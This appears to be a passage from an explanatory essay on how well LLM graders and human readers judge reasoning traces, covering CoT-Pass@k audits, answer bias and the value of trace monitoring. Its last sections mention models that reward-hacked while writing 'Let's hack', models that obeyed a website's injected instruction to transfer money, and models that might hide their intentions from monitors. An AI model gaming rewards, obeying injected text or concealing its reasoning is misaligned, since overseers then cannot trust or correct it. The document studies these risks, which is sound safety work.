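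The graders' mistakes are partly excusable. The changed number was chosen at random from the middle of a long trace, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used it. If the argument continued with the right value, a reader could reasonably treat the change as a typo. Deleting a quarter of the reasoning looks more serious, though in the last quarter of a long trace the model may only be rechecking an answer it has already found.

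For the last row, the auditors replaced every occurrence of the right answer with the same wrong number. In the triangle example, this would give 5 + 12 + 13 = 31, followed by the answer 31. These copies contain more false statements than those in the row above, but V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 approved them more often. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two graders' verdicts depend mainly on whether the trace and answer agree.

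Whether the answer was right affected the graders' verdicts more than whether the trace agreed with it, perhaps because the graders often solved the problem themselves. V4-Flash approved 93 percent of the unaltered solutions but only 25 percent of those in which the trace and answer agreed on a wrong result, even though trace and answer matched in both cases. Agreement still made a wrong answer easier to miss, especially when the answer was nearly right. Qwen3.6 approved 71 percent of the wrong answers that matched the trace and were within 1 percent of the true value, but 26 percent of those that were more than double it.

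Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much the grader changes the score. With 64 attempts per problem, CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points below Pass@k for models from the Qwen2.5 family, but only 4.1 points below for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The grader, Qwen3.6, approved 61.6 percent of the older models' right answers and 94.8 percent of the newer models'. Repeated attempts magnify this difference, because a problem counts if the grader approves just one solution. If a problem has two solutions with right answers and the verdicts are independent, then at these approval rates the grader would reject both 15 percent of the time for the older models and 0.3 percent of the time for the newer ones.

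The newer models may reason better, or they may write faulty reasoning that graders find more convincing. We can't tell which from a grader that misses planted errors. Some of the remaining gap came from unfinished judgments rather than differences in reasoning. When Gemma 4 graded the Qwen3.5 models' solutions to competition problems, it ran out of tokens in 33 to 54 percent of judgments, and these could not count as approvals. Counting them as approvals would have removed 93 percent of a 5.7-point gap.

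Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes such a metric publish how the grader responds to errors planted in solutions that reach the right answer. They also recommend reporting the score next to plain Pass@k, so that readers can see what the grader adds.

### How a right answer protects a flawed argument

The graders in the audit were open models. The strongest commercial models do better but are still unreliable. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning. The flaws were missing premises, missing steps, shuffled steps, or circular arguments. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw. OpenAI's o1 noticed it in 25.2 percent of solutions, GPT-5 in 51.6 percent, and the best grader, Claude Fable 5, in 83.4 percent.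 Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7 percent of the problems itself.

Some of these failures are disputable. One problem concerns a boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, and Sun and colleagues object that the grader credited the solution with an equation that does not appear in it. But the solution does state in words that 20 and its double make 60, which is what the equation means. Whether a missing step in an easy problem counts as an error also depends on the grader's standards, and human graders noticed such gaps at only about the rate expected by chance.

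An intervention gives clearer evidence that the final answer affects the verdict. For each of four open models, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the model had approved and added one to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Depending on the model, 50.5 to 87.3 percent of the approvals became rejections. Rejecting a wrong answer is reasonable, but the reasoning was already flawed, and the models had approved it when the answer was right.

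### Fluent reasoning for wrong answers

A trace can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, and it got 23.2 percent right. Other models then judged each answer with and without the trace. The table, calculated from the published figures, shows the share of answers each grader accepted, first without the trace and then with it.

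| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

Reading the trace made Qwen3-8B much easier to fool. One of its traces placed the Green Day song "21 Guns" on the wrong album, then named the wrong woman as the girl in the video. The reasoning after the first mistake was consistent, and weak graders accepted it.

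Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the traces to reject most of the wrong answers, but it also rejected 44 percent of the right ones, compared with 9 percent when it saw only the answer. A strict reader of the steps will reject a correct answer if the trace contains an error that didn't affect the answer. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces, every grader, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers after reading them.

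To find out what the graders were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences of general knowledge at the start of each trace, such as a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers stayed the same, but Qwen3-8B's approval rate fell from 91.0 to 61.0 percent, and GPT-4o's from 48.6 to 18.4 percent. Making all four sentences false lowered Qwen3-8B's rate further, to 47.6 percent, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, to 23.4 percent. For both graders, inserting the sentences changed the approval rate more than making them false did. Since the false sentences were also irrelevant, the experiment doesn't measure how graders respond to a false statement that the argument depends on.

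### Whether to reward relevance and coherence

The best argument for still rewarding relevance and coherence is that many errors in intermediate text do no harm. If a system writes a document, answers one question from it and deletes it, a wrong date in a side remark is harmless. Penalizing every false statement might lead the model to write less and omit helpful facts. It would also penalize the false starts a reasoning model makes on the way to an answer. In the earlier two-state chain with repair, a grader that rejected every trace containing an error would discard more than four fifths of the right answers. The abstract of *Beyond Factuality* likewise ranks relevance and coherence above small factual mistakes, but the paper's correlations give little support for this.

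But systems don't always delete the text. If an assistant stores its paragraph about Canberra, which has the wrong founding date, the user may ask about that date a month later. A false sentence is also more likely to change the answer when it bears directly on the question.

Coherent falsehoods are also harder to catch. In the audit of CoT-Pass@k, Qwen3.6 failed to approve 66 percent of wrong answers that clashed with the trace but only 46 percent of those that matched it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes the same danger for human readers. Language models drafted a legal judgment in a written test for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, yet GPT-4.1's text was almost indistinguishable from a professional's, and the paper warns that non-experts may rely on such documents. GPT-4o gave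 the zeros, scoring the law separately from the language. A single score for overall quality could have hidden the failure.

A developer can reasonably reward relevance and coherence in text that the system will discard, if something else checks the facts the answer depends on. Text that the system stores or shows to people needs a stricter check, because nobody knows in advance which of its facts will be needed to answer later questions.

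### What people make of the traces

Bhambri and colleagues, whose training experiments compared correct and wrong traces, also asked 100 people to rate traces for questions about events that overlap in time. Each group of 25 saw one of four kinds: DeepSeek-R1's original traces, summaries of them, explanations based on them, or short correct traces written by a program. The table gives two of the ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

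| Kind of trace | Helped me understand the model's conclusion | Mentally demanding to read |
|---|---|---|
| R1's original | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Written by a program | 4.86 | 2.31 |

People found the program's traces clearest and R1's hardest to follow. Separately, Bhambri and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on each kind of trace. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, and the program's traces gave the lowest. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the text a model learns from and the text users see as separate problems.

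This is sensible advice, but the experiment doesn't show that unclear writing helps a model. R1's traces are long and wandering, while the program's traces only name the type of question and quote the relevant facts. R1's traces may have been more useful for training because they contain more worked reasoning, and harder to read just because they are longer.

The ratings don't show whether people can detect mistakes either, because participants rated how clear the traces seemed and were not asked to find errors. They gave R1's traces only 3.34 for consistency with the supplied facts, although Bhambri and colleagues used only R1 traces that reached the right answer. Readers may have assumed that untidy traces were unreliable. A summary is easier to read than a full trace, but it could leave out the false step or expression of doubt that would have warned the user.

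Sun and colleagues tested whether people can find mistakes by having 195 adults in the United States solve school mathematics problems and grade solutions to other problems. The participants solved 80.8 percent of the problems and noticed the flaw in 74.5 percent of the solutions that had flawed reasoning but a right answer. That is better than most of the nine models did, but the models' set also included harder problems. The participants were also more suspicious in general. They marked down 17 percent of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5 percent.

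Readers can find some flaws only by checking the steps against the question. On the longest arithmetic problems that Puduppully and colleagues tested, more than half of the invalid traces that ended in right answers contained no arithmetic error but used the wrong quantity.

### Whether a reader comes too late

Jia and Mu argue that their results create a structural problem for monitors, the people or programs that read traces and raise alarms. On easy tasks, the model's answer doesn't depend on its steps, so the trace provides no information about the answer. On hard tasks, the model follows wrong steps, so errors reach the answer before a monitor can intervene.

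The claim about easy tasks is roughly right for a single wrong step. In Gemma's school mathematics, about 4 percent of planted errors reached the final answer, so about 96 of every 100 such errors a reader flagged would come with a correct final answer. Errors in long sums reached the answer about 16 times as often, so an error flagged there is far more likely to come with a wrong one. By this measure, reading the trace is most useful on hard tasks.

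A reader who checks the steps after the model finishes writing is not too late if nobody has acted on the answer yet. If a trace gives the longest side of the triangle as 16 cm and concludes that the perimeter is 33 cm, the error does no harm until somebody cuts 33 cm of wire. Before then, anyone can check the written 16 by squaring it. Propagation even helps the reader, because the false step that led to the wrong answer is in the text, where a mistake the model never wrote down could not be found. Jia and Mu concede in their discussion that a monitor can catch such errors if it acts before the model commits.

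Users decide when to rely on a written answer, and the program running an agent can delay an action, such as deleting a file, until a check is complete. Waiting slows the agent and becomes impractical if thousands of small actions each need approval. Jia and Mu's objection therefore applies best to fast agents whose actions nobody can undo.

Finding the error is a more serious obstacle than timing. Tu and colleagues doubt that a model can reliably judge reasoning if it can't tell whether the answer is right. This is too pessimistic for some errors, such as a wrong multiplication, which a program can catch and which takes less skill to check than the problem takes to solve. The doubt is more convincing for missing assumptions or an unsuitable method. Length is another obstacle. On four of the five problem sets in the CoT-Pass@k audit, the median solution was between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens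 long, far more than most people would read to check one answer.

### The case for reading traces anyway

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, defends monitoring mainly as a way to detect bad intentions rather than arithmetic slips. It gives two reasons to expect useful information in a trace. A model can't complete sufficiently hard tasks without writing down some of its reasoning. It often writes down its reasoning on easier tasks too, though this habit is less dependable.

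The first reason fits Jia and Mu's results well. Models depend on the text in the tasks where they most often followed wrong steps, so the text in those tasks is most likely to contain something that matters. If the most dangerous plans also require long reasoning, as the position paper suggests, they should be among the easier plans to find in traces. The paper acknowledges that some harmful actions may need little reasoning and that a model might learn to hide its intentions.

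Monitoring has already worked in practice. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their traces, and others have written that they were transferring money because a website had instructed them to. Developers have also found broken tests by reading traces. A stated plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate even if the rest of the trace is incomplete or full of errors. The absence of a stated plan is much weaker evidence, because the model may have had one and left it out.

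False alarms need not rule out monitoring either. If another attempt takes little compute, the system can replace a suspicious action without checking whether the alarm was justified. The same approach would work for suspected factual errors, except where the model makes the same mistake on every attempt.

Grading traces can conflict with using them for monitoring. The position paper warns that rewarding a model for valid, short or well-styled steps may make its traces a less accurate record of how it reaches its decisions. It also says that rewarding the steps could lead models to reason more safely, and does not settle whether that benefit outweighs the risk. A reward based on a grader that gives high scores to fluent but false steps would not be worth that risk, because the model could learn to score well without reasoning any better. Other kinds of training may keep traces useful for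 monitoring. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded traces for carrying information about the model's output, without using a monitor's verdicts, and found that unsafe behaviour became easier to predict from the traces.
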